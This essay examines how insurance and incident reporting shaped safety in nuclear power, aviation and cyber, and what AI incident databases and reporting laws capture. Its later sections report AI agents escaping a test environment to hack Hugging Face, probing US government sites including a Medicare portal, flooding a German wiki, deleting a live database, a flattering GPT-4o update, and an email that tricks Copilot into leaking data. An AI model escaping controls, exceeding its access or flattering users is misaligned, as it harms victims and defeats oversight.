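The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did little measurable harm to the public but ruined a reactor. The clean-up cost about $1 billion, and the owner had only $300 million of property insurance. Operators then founded a mutual, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to cover the cost of replacement electricity during long shutdowns. It later also insured damage to the plants. NEIL covers its members' own losses, not those of people living nearby, so members have good reason to inspect one another's plants.

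Operators also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to each plant for a couple of weeks, usually every two years. They watch how people work, examine maintenance and training, and grade the plant from 1 to 5. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

Rees thought embarrassment mattered more than money. INPO kept its grades from the public but disclosed them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run company had to sit among colleagues who knew its grade. The disclosure was aimed at the few people who understood what a grade meant and had something to lose from a bad one.

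Peer pressure from INPO didn't always work by itself. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed it in 1987, after control-room operators were found sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the operating company's management, and the company's most senior executives soon left. Rees concluded that peer pressure needed a government regulator behind it. INPO and the regulator could also both miss serious problems. In 2002, after years of inspections, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

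American reactors became more reliable. They produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. But the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and electricity markets later made each hour of running time more valuable. Since every operator joined INPO, there are no similar American plants outside it to use as a comparison. The case for INPO rests mainly on Rees's account of how managers behaved, which is persuasive but doesn't measure the size of INPO's effect.

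Critics of Price-Anderson object that its cap on the industry's liability is a subsidy. After the Fukushima disaster, the Japanese government estimated total costs at more than 20 trillion yen, around ten times the cover available in the United States. In a comparable American accident, victims or taxpayers would bear most of the loss unless Congress made the industry pay more. The annual value of the cap to the industry depends on the chance of such an accident, which nobody knows well. The Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 per reactor in 2008, while some academic estimates were several times higher.

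The criticism seems correct but incomplete, because few operators could pay $100 billion under ordinary liability either. The scheme at least collects more money than one bankrupt company could provide, and it pays largely without disputes over fault.

### The near miss that nobody passed on

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

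The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which had technical expertise and no power to punish anyone. The scheme is now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the sender. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart or a badly placed runway light, they alert whoever can fix it. The other reports go into a searchable public database, and some appear in a monthly bulletin.

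Pilots who file reports also get limited immunity, which gives them a reason to report honest mistakes. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. These can show that a chart confuses people, but not how often anything happens or whether American aviation is safer this year than last. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody knows what share of mistakes it captures. If air traffic computers began to flag altitude errors automatically, for example, more pilots would file reports to protect themselves, and the count would rise even if they were flying as accurately as before.

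For the same reason, nobody can say how many crashes the system has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but engines, navigation and pilot training have also improved. The TWA crash also led the FAA to require alarms that warn crews when they are about to hit the ground, which would have made that sort of accident rarer even without a reporting system.

Pilots report incidents because reporting protects them and because their own lives are at risk in a crash. Insurance prices play no part. Airlines buy liability cover, but an insurer can't use a report without a name to raise anybody's premium.

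### Conditions the three industries shared

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes both the aviation system and Price-Anderson as models for AI. Whether similar systems would work for AI depends on how closely it resembles aviation and nuclear power.

In each of these industries, the people who had to change belonged to a small group or a single profession. There were only a few dozen utilities, so their chief executives could meet in one room. Anaesthetists and pilots were far more numerous, but they had similar training and did much the same job everywhere, so a lesson from one hospital or cockpit applied in others. Frontier developers are an even smaller group than the utilities, but deployers don't share a profession, so a lesson from one may not apply to another.

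Investigators could determine why an anesthesia accident had happened. For example, a misplaced breathing tube deprives the patient of oxygen, and a capnograph reveals the misplacement. Investigators of an AI incident can often reconstruct what the model did, but they may not be able to explain why, or tell whether a new safeguard would prevent a similar incident.

Each record had readers with the authority to act on it. The ASA could write a standard that courts and insurers would take seriously, the FAA could redraw a chart, and INPO had the backing of NEIL and the regulator. The Closed Claims Project and the aviation system removed names, and INPO kept its grades within the industry, so none of them relied on shaming companies in public. A database of press reports is quite different, because the company's name is often the main thing a reader learns from it.

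In anesthesia and nuclear power, the technology changed slowly enough that lessons were still useful even when they took years to learn. Cheney says an anesthesia claim usually closes and enters the database about five years after the injury. Patients' lungs still worked the same way by then, and most of the reactors running in 1990 had been running or under construction in 1979. AI has changed faster than this, and ChatGPT, for example, did not exist five years before October 2026.

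## Cyber insurance as the closest precedent

Cyber insurance pays businesses for losses from hacking, data theft and computer failures, including the cost of lawsuits from people whose data they failed to protect. Insurers have sold it since about 2000, even though computer crime, like AI, changes faster than they can settle claims. Supporters and critics of AI insurance both treat cyber insurance as the market to learn from.

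Cyber risk resembles AI risk partly because attackers adapt. A hacker who meets a new defence looks for a way round it, so last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's. Anaesthesia insurers did not face this problem when hospitals adopted the capnograph. Companies also tend not to disclose attacks unless the law requires it, which leaves insurers short of data. And because thousands of businesses rely on the same few operating systems and cloud providers, one fault can hurt them all at once, which insurers call accumulation risk. AI is similarly concentrated, since three companies' models account for over 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

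Cyber insurance is an imperfect precedent for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point out that cyber incidents are almost always deliberate, whereas AI also causes accidental harm, which in theory should be easier to predict. They doubt that this will help much while the technology changes so quickly. Two other differences matter for safety spending. Most buyers of cyber insurance use software from outside vendors, whose contracts usually limit what they owe when it fails, so the evidence applies more directly to deployers than to developers. Also, unlike an AI developer whose system harms other people, a ransomware victim suffers most of the damage itself, so it has a reason to protect its computers even without an insurer.

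### From stolen records to ransomware

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal information. Those people could sue, and the lawsuits were often the largest direct cost of a breach. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 survey in which the average breached firm spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on sending the notices. Insurers began to sell cover for the lawsuits, so a compulsory public record had helped to create both the liability and the market for insuring it.

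In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting in Washington on how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials believed insurers would spread good security as they had spread sprinklers and smoke detectors. The market began to grow rapidly around 2016. By 2020 at least four million American firms had cyber insurance, twice as many as four years earlier, according to *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023).

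Cyber insurance was very profitable at first. Trout gives 40 to 60 per cent as a typical target for an insurer's loss ratio, the share of its premiums that it pays out in claims. In 2017 the ratio for American cyber insurance was 32.4 per cent, even though the NotPetya malware caused about $3 billion of insured losses worldwide that year. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers had priced in such disasters. But the ratio was low partly because some of the largest NotPetya claims fell on other kinds of policy. The drug maker Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under property insurance that neither named nor clearly excluded cyberattacks, which insurers call silent cover.

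Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them, then surged. The loss ratio rose from about 45 per cent in 2019 to about 67 per cent in 2020, according to figures from American insurance regulators. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) recount in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

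Trout blames the surge in losses on the COVID-19 pandemic, which almost nobody had foreseen and which sent staff home to work on poorly protected computers. The pandemic probably explains part of the surge, but losses were already rising in 2019. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers could have reduced the losses by requiring better security earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the surge was simply bad luck.

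According to Trout, loss ratios have since returned to their earlier levels. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums afterwards. Insurers covered between $400 million and $1.5 billion of the total loss, which Trout puts in the tens of billions of dollars.

Worldwide cyber insurance premiums are now about $16 billion a year. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to grow from small beginnings as cyber insurance did. They may well be right, but the market could grow without improving safety.

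### Profit without inspection

An insurer can make money without knowing which of its customers are careful, because premiums based on revenue and industry can cover its claims on average. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that most cyber insurers set premiums this way. A company that improves its security then pays the same premium as before, like the developer with the flat premium in the $10 billion example.

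Insurers usually ask about security in a long questionnaire. A typical question is whether the company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. A company can honestly answer yes but have forgotten a few old accounts, any one of which could let an attacker in. A proper check would require specialists and access to the company's network. Brokers and customers press insurers to keep assessments light, and an insurer that refuses may lose the sale to one that agrees. Woods and Böhme, in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, likewise blame an oversupply of insurance, along with ignorance about which precautions work. CSIS observes that the market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers told insurers.

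Moral hazard may nonetheless have been modest. Trout and colleagues report that among businesses with cyber insurance, the policy covers only 28 per cent of losses in the average breach. A company that bears the other 72 per cent keeps most of its reason to be careful. But even a perfectly calculated premium discount for better security would pass on only the insurer's 28 per cent share of the avoided losses.

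Trout's main reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is that a premium can help even if it ignores precautions, because one that grows with the scale of a business discourages it from expanding a risky activity too fast. This argument fits AI better than cyber insurance. Hardly any company would shrink its revenue to save on a cyber premium, and revenue is a poor measure of how exposed its computers are. An AI insurer could charge by how much a customer uses a model, which is closer to the source of the risk. Trout accepts that such a premium would not reward a safer model.

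### Reports that nobody writes

A company that discovers a breach usually calls its insurer's hotline, and a law firm often answers. The lawyers hire technical investigators from the insurer's approved list. Woods and colleagues studied this arrangement through 69 interviews with investigators, insurers, lawyers and others. One law firm had a relationship with 80 per cent of the insurers they examined.

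Lawyers run breach investigations largely because of how American lawsuits work. A plaintiff can demand a company's internal documents, but privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice. If a lawyer hires the investigators and directs their work, the company can argue that their findings are part of that advice. Courts don't always accept this argument. After a court ordered the bank Capital One in 2020 to hand over a report on its data breach, some lawyers concluded that it was safer to have no report. One lawyer reported getting written reports about 75 per cent of the time before the ruling and going without them at least 75 per cent of the time afterwards.

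The investigators also learned to be careful about wording. One described a long argument over whether a report could state that "the server was vulnerable". Most of the lawyers preferred to give security recommendations aloud or on slides, because a written list of improvements would help a plaintiff show what the company should have done sooner.

Insurers therefore learn little from the breaches they pay for. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5 per cent of claims. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on the same research, quotes a broker who said that lawyers would show insurers slides but not let them photograph the screen. The anaesthetists' reviewers worked from full malpractice files, whereas a cyber insurer's file may hold little more than notes of a phone call.

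Insurers mostly accept this because they also pay for the lawsuits. A report they could use to prevent future breaches could cost them money on the current one. Several interviewees also thought that insurers were afraid of losing customers if they asked for more. Abraham and Schwarcz had warned that insurers might defeat claims instead of preventing losses, and even Trout agrees that this happened in cyber insurance.

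The harm from this secrecy is less certain. Most of the lawyers said companies were no less likely to act on spoken advice, but a large minority disagreed, and Woods and colleagues warn that lawyers have an interest in not blaming their own profession. Their study didn't measure whether secretive companies suffered more breaches later. It also found that small firms with no plan for an attack benefit by getting experienced help quickly, typically at a 30 per cent discount. Cyber insurers seem to have done more to limit the damage from attacks than to prevent them.

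### What changed after the ransomware losses

The losses of 2020 gave insurers a reason to demand better security and the power to do so, since companies had fewer alternatives. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that insurers came to agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack). Insurers also began scanning customers' systems continuously, sometimes with help from the cloud companies that host them, instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire.

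This is the strongest evidence against Schwarcz and Wolff's view that insurers barely affect security. A company that can't buy cover without multi-factor authentication is in much the same position as a Michigan petrol station with a bare steel tank. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge the requirements but say insurers still struggle to check them and don't know which ones matter most. Scanning answers only part of this objection, because an insurer can find an exposed server from the internet but can't see whether every employee's account has the protection the company claims.

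Public evidence that the required controls reduce claims is limited and comes largely from companies with a commercial interest in the findings. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared hundreds of North American organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with its records of cyber claims. Organisations that applied secure settings to their systems automatically were about six times less likely to have had an incident. Those that used multi-factor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely, and the broker found that it helped only when used for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data.

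Marsh McLennan sells cyber policies and security advice, so it benefits if customers believe controls work. The organisations also reported their own precautions, and those with automatic settings probably had better technical staff, who would have prevented some attacks in other ways. Still, the weak result for multi-factor authentication is worth taking seriously, because insurers pushed that control especially hard and a broker had no obvious reason to understate its effect. The result also supports Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint about questionnaires, since a simple yes on a form would hide the gaps that make the control fail.

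The later fall in loss ratios doesn't show that insurers' demands improved security. If an insurer with a loss ratio of 67 per cent doubles its premiums and pays the same claims, the ratio drops to about 34 per cent even if security hasn't improved. The attacks had also frightened companies, which gave them a reason to act regardless of what insurers demanded. Insurers probably sped up the adoption of multi-factor authentication, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. That would require comparing insured firms with similar firms that weren't required to adopt it.

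The gains may also fade. Trout and colleagues warn that when prices are low and insurers compete for customers, underwriters find it harder to insist on good security, which makes another round of losses more likely.

### Sharing what insurers know

For two decades most insurers kept their claims data to themselves. In 2021 several large ones founded CyberAcuView, which pools its members' data and shares its analysis with them. There seems to be no published evidence that this has made prices more accurate. Pooling also can't recover information that lawyers kept out of the files, such as which safeguards a company had when it was attacked.

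Laws that require disclosure have a longer record. According to Trout, breach notices pushed insurers and their customers to prevent incidents rather than hide them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared American states that adopted notification laws at different times and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 per cent. Some of that reduction may have come from people protecting their bank accounts after receiving a notice, rather than from companies spending more on security.

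The notices cover only personal data, so they told insurers little about ransomware or sabotage. In 2022 President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires companies that run essential services to report serious attacks to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in October 2025 that reporting would begin the following year. Even on that schedule, the law came too late to help insurers price the ransomware surge, and insurers will need several years of reports before anyone can tell whether it improves prices. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the government lost 20 years by assuming that insurers would gather the data.

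### Failures that AI insurers could avoid

Adaptive attackers and shared suppliers are features of the technology, so policy wording cannot remove them. Cyber insurers have responded to the largest risks by limiting how much cover they sell and by excluding some state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. AI insurers face the same temptation, and the technology they insure changes faster.

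Few cyber incidents end in a lawsuit, as Woods and colleagues note, so insurers could have chosen to require written findings, at least for minor incidents. Trout and colleagues propose that AI insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. They think AI data will be easier to share than cyber data, because the rate at which a model invents facts doesn't help a hacker or identify a customer. That is true of test results but less so of the records from a serious accident, which may contain private conversations and which the victim's lawyers will certainly want.

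Schwarcz and colleagues propose changing the law so that cyberattack investigators' work stays confidential whether or not a lawyer directs it, while the breached company must disclose specific technical evidence. Investigators could then write frankly, and victims would still get the facts they need to sue. The same rule might work for AI incidents, where developers have similar reasons to avoid keeping records.

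The competition that keeps inspections light is harder to fix. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers and supervisors to press for minimum requirements across the market. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require audits, tests and incident reports directly. The two proposals are compatible, and both assume that insurers left to themselves will repeat what they did before 2020.

AI insurers would also need to find precautions that last. Multi-factor authentication has remained useful as attackers changed their methods, because it limits what a thief can do with a stolen password no matter how he got it. A cold store's separate alarm circuit also lasts, because it works whichever model runs the refrigeration. It is much less clear which of a developer's own precautions would still work on a model two generations later.

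## What AI incident databases record and miss

AI insurers have few claims of their own to study, so public collections of AI incidents are an obvious place to start. Five are particularly relevant to developers, and each counts something slightly different.

| Collection | Who sorts the reports | What makes one record | Events that caused no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | An incident, with all the reports about it attached | Included if harm nearly happened |
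| OECD monitor | Language models | A cluster of news articles | A separate category, called hazards |
| AIAAIC Repository | Human curators | An incident or controversy | Included if harm was possible |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Nobody separately, since it reuses the AI Incident Database's records | An incident, with extra labels | As in the AI Incident Database |
| Agent Incident Registry | One curator and a second reviewer | An event, campaign or vulnerability involving an AI agent | Included, with a label |

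Volunteers send published reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Each incident gets one ID number, however many articles cover it. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents between May and July 2026, the last being Incident 1618. Atherton had counted 109 for the previous three months.

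This increase of more than a third doesn't mean that AI became more dangerous. At least 15 of the new incidents involve fake images and videos from Kosovo, because Atherton, one of the editors, had searched the local press for cases that foreign media missed. Another is a failure of Google's earthquake alerts in February 2023. The counts for past years also keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

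The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a much larger collection, which its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. Another model writes a summary from three of the articles and checks whether the event matches an existing record. The OECD mentions no human editor and doesn't verify the articles.

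In May 2026 the OECD monitor held about 19,500 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. One entry was a warning that advanced AI might cause a global asset collapse, with a date of 1 December 2026.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) also accepts submissions from the public. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* labels the AI Incident Database's records by cause, type of harm and level of risk, so adding the two totals would count the same events twice. An earlier edition of the tracker classed only 2 per cent of incidents as happening before deployment. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, belongs to this category.

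The newest of the five covers only AI agents. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source up to early September 2026 and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records, each with a link and a supporting quotation. The registry separates harm that happened from harm that somebody showed was possible. The first group includes a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025. An email that could trick Microsoft's Copilot into leaking data is in the second, because researchers found the flaw and nobody documented harm to customers.

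Of the registry's 487 records, 184 involve actual harm. Security disclosures and research demonstrations make up 285 records, and five of those involve harm, so the share of harmful incidents in the registry depends heavily on how much security researchers publish. Among cases where a generative AI agent had acted, Kumar and colleagues found that the share was 24 per cent, rising to 40 per cent when they excluded records from the ten websites that had supplied the most.

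### One attack in two databases

The attack on Hugging Face shows how far such counts can diverge. The AI Incident Database lists it as a single record, *Incident 1604*, with twelve reports attached, including statements from both companies. Atherton's notes give a timeline from early July to 25 September, when outside researchers published a technical reconstruction.

The OECD monitor has at least ten records of the same attack or its aftermath. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July, before the public knew whose agent was responsible. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) followed a day later, and the software evidently didn't merge the two. More records appeared as newspapers returned to the story. Such duplicates are likely because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later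 articles tend to become separate events.

Some of these records contradict each other. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July, while OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to 22 July. According to the record of 21 July, nobody stole customer data, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) lists the removal of data among the harms. Both could be true if the data was internal, but an insurer estimating the cost would need to know whether it was.

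The later records mix the attack with other events. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) classes the news of OpenAI's two-week pause as an incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the attack with the takeover of a German programming site, where agents posted more than 18,000 messages. An insurer that counted records would conclude that there had been ten separate failures, and would wrongly include the pause, which was a precaution.

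Because each incident gets one record, the number of records understates the harm when an incident affects many people. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two records from 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 from 2025, which together represented between 10,000 and 110,000 cases.

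The number of records rose from two to 12, and the number of cases rose from two to tens of thousands. Most of those cases must come from three records that describe problems affecting many users, one of them based on figures from OpenAI. Similar conversations presumably took place in 2024, before OpenAI published a number, so neither rise measures how much worse the problem became.

### What an insurer would need to know

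An insurer needs to know the cost of each incident and how much the model is used, and also what caused the failure, which version of the model was involved and which safeguards were running.

Even the Hugging Face attack, probably the best-documented incident of 2026, leaves most of these questions unanswered. There is no public estimate of its cost. The AI Incident Database lists GPT-5.6 Sol and an unidentified unreleased model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the unreleased model, which was mainly responsible, was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that the models were running with reduced safeguards. An insurer can learn little from this about a business that uses the public version with its normal safeguards.

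ORX News' *OpenAI agent autonomously conducts cyberattack at tech firm in testing* offers paying subscribers extra data fields and source material, which may provide some further details. But a subscription service can't supply facts that OpenAI and Hugging Face haven't disclosed. Kumar and colleagues included fields for financial loss and for how safeguards performed, but left them out of their analysis because too few public sources contained the information. They warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or how well safeguards work.

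Investigators need access to the developer's records to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three things they need: logs of what the agent did, documentation of how the developer built it, and information about the tools it used. In the cold-storage case, the logs might show that the agent saw the rising pressure and dismissed it. The documentation might include a standing instruction to ignore brief spikes, and the tool records might show that the sensor had been sending false readings all week. Each cause would require a different repair, and perhaps a claim on a different company's insurer.

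Public databases rarely contain this material, much of which is commercially sensitive or private. Even having all of it may not be enough to identify an incident's cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company could say only that the problem may have come from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

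Many failures never reach a database because nobody notices them. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent often keeps producing plausible but wrong results instead of crashing, and a customer may discover the error months later or not at all.

The amount of use is missing almost everywhere. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count of incidents combines three things, which multiply together:

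recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that somebody records

If recorded incidents double in a year while use grows to four and a half times its earlier level, harm per use may have fallen by 56 per cent, or it may be unchanged while journalists and editors record a much smaller share of the harm. It is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

### Measuring incidents against use

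Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, using public data from 2023 to 2025. They made one index of AI incidents and another of AI use. For each index, they set every data series to 1 in its first year, usually 2023, and then averaged the series.

The incident index has four parts. One covers incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI, and another covers lawsuits about the same technologies. The other two come from disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts Anthropic banned and the amount of material each company reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

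The usage index combines the number of people using Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and what businesses spend on access to models. Trout and colleagues gave business spending double weight because the other measures mostly reflect consumer use.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so recorded incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 per cent.

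Trout and colleagues then checked whether the result depended on any one series. Leaving out each series in turn gave a ratio between 0.11 and 0.31. They also left out each possible pair from each index, and the ratio fell in 35 of the 36 combinations. It rose sharply in the other, which excluded both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits and so relied entirely on the companies' disclosures. They attribute the rise partly to missing data for 2023.

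These tests can't detect a bias that several series share. The AI Incident Database and the lawsuits both depend on outsiders noticing a failure and acting on it. Newspapers may lose interest in chatbot mistakes as the mistakes become familiar. Use has also grown 19-fold, and a database with a few editors can't process 19 times as many reports. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AI Incident Database is growing, and that this outweighs the extra coverage AI now attracts.

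If underreporting explained the whole decline, the share of incidents recorded would have to have fallen by four-fifths, for example from one in ten to one in fifty. That would be a large change for two years, but it isn't impossible.

The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation and reporting figures grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio between them fell by only about 12 per cent. The comparison avoids the problem of fading press interest, but it measures how much abuse OpenAI or its users caught, including harm that OpenAI prevented, so better detection could have hidden a larger improvement. Use has almost certainly grown faster than recorded incidents, but the evidence that AI became much safer per use is weak.

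The index also weights a wrong answer about a refund the same as a death. Trout and colleagues believe the worst incidents are becoming more severe. If incidents per use fell by 80 per cent while the average claim became five times as large, an insurer's expected cost per use wouldn't change.

The OECD has measured incidents as a share of AI news and found that the share has fallen. But that could happen just because companies launched more products and newspapers covered them.

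### What developers have to report

Developers hold much of the missing information, and a few laws now require them to give some of it to governments. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. It has 15 days to report other serious incidents, which include serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but it doesn't have to report near misses.

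Article 73 of the EU AI Act is likely to produce few incident reports until the duties for high-risk systems apply. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the law classifies as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the postponement for high-risk systems doesn't affect it. A business that only uses such a model has no duty under Article 55.

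California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to frontier developers. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by loss of control of a model. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if no one is harmed.

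New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition. An earlier version would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under California's law depends on the law's wording. The attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the law's criterion for deception. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but the law excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit that deception. Lawyers could argue over whether a test of hacking ability counts as such a test, or whether breaking through a network barrier is deceptive.

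None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports themselves. Mengesha and colleagues add that European reports go to different parts of the EU system, which have no duty to combine them. Insurers have no special right to see the reports. An insurer could ask a developer it covers for a copy, but it couldn't compare that developer with the rest of the industry. These laws may help regulators investigate a developer, but they do little to help the insurers, customers and plaintiffs who might press it to spend more on safety.

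### The Medicare portal

Without a legal deadline, the developer decides when to disclose an incident. One of the summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites occurred in June and involved a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

At least ten weeks passed between the incident and the report, and for more than four of them OpenAI didn't know what had happened. A reporting deadline normally runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so it can't shorten that part of the delay. Even a 15-day limit like California's would have led to an earlier report only if OpenAI had found out before 26 August. Better monitoring might have saved more time than a stricter deadline.

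Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed the July attack itself and told the public within days. When a victim doesn't notice an attack, outsiders depend entirely on the developer to disclose it. The AI Incident Database charts the time between each incident and the first published report about it. The chart makes reporting look faster than it is because it omits incidents that nobody has reported yet.

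### Liability and the reluctance to keep records

A developer decides whether to look for a possible incident, whether to write down what happened and whether to tell anyone. A reporting law mainly affects the last decision. If reports lead to lawsuits, a developer may look less hard or write less down. Some companies that had suffered security breaches wrote less down when their lawyers advised them not to produce written reports.

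A New York Times article attached to Incident 1604 reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives warnings about the company's security months before its agents went rogue, and that the executives ignored the warnings. Lawyers worry about emails like these because a company wants employees to send them, but they are also the evidence a plaintiff would most like to find.

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI developers avoid keeping records for this reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed attacks by their models in July 2026, despite the legal risk. But those attacks had outside victims, who might have revealed them anyway, so the disclosures are weak evidence of how developers handle failures that only they can see.

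Near misses are the hardest events for incident databases to capture, but insurers and rival developers could learn the most from them because serious AI accidents are still rare. Trout and colleagues doubt that any voluntary scheme will persuade developers to share near misses that could damage their reputations, and conclude that governments will have to require some disclosure. Article 73 leaves out near misses, and California's law includes only a narrow group of them.

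Confidential reporting would reduce the conflict, as it did for pilots who report to NASA, but customers and injured people couldn't use the reports. It could therefore better inform safety work without giving a reluctant developer any more reason to pay for that work.

McGregor recommends that governments building a database start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and label the data clearly as security data. Governments already have decades of experience in collecting reports of software vulnerabilities, and companies generally accept that sharing them helps everyone. Collecting evidence of harmful products is politically harder because it can increase the liability of powerful firms. He suggests that once a government has the staff and systems to handle security reports, it can extend them to other harms. He sees a similar opportunity in a federal incident reporting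 bill, introduced in Congress in June 2026, that starts with voluntary measures.

He urges companies to turn incidents into engineering requirements. He also tells their lawyers that AI products are broadly becoming safer and that incident reporting is the best way to support that claim. That argument gives only companies with good records a reason to publish their incidents.

Starting with security would leave out most of the harms that lead to lawsuits, though it seems politically realistic. Of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July, Atherton placed only 11 in the group that covers AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Another 11 involved chatbots and self-harm, violence or other dangers to their users, and 18 involved robotaxis and other machines in the physical world. A liability insurer would want to know about those incidents too.

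## What insurers now offer, exclude and ask of AI companies

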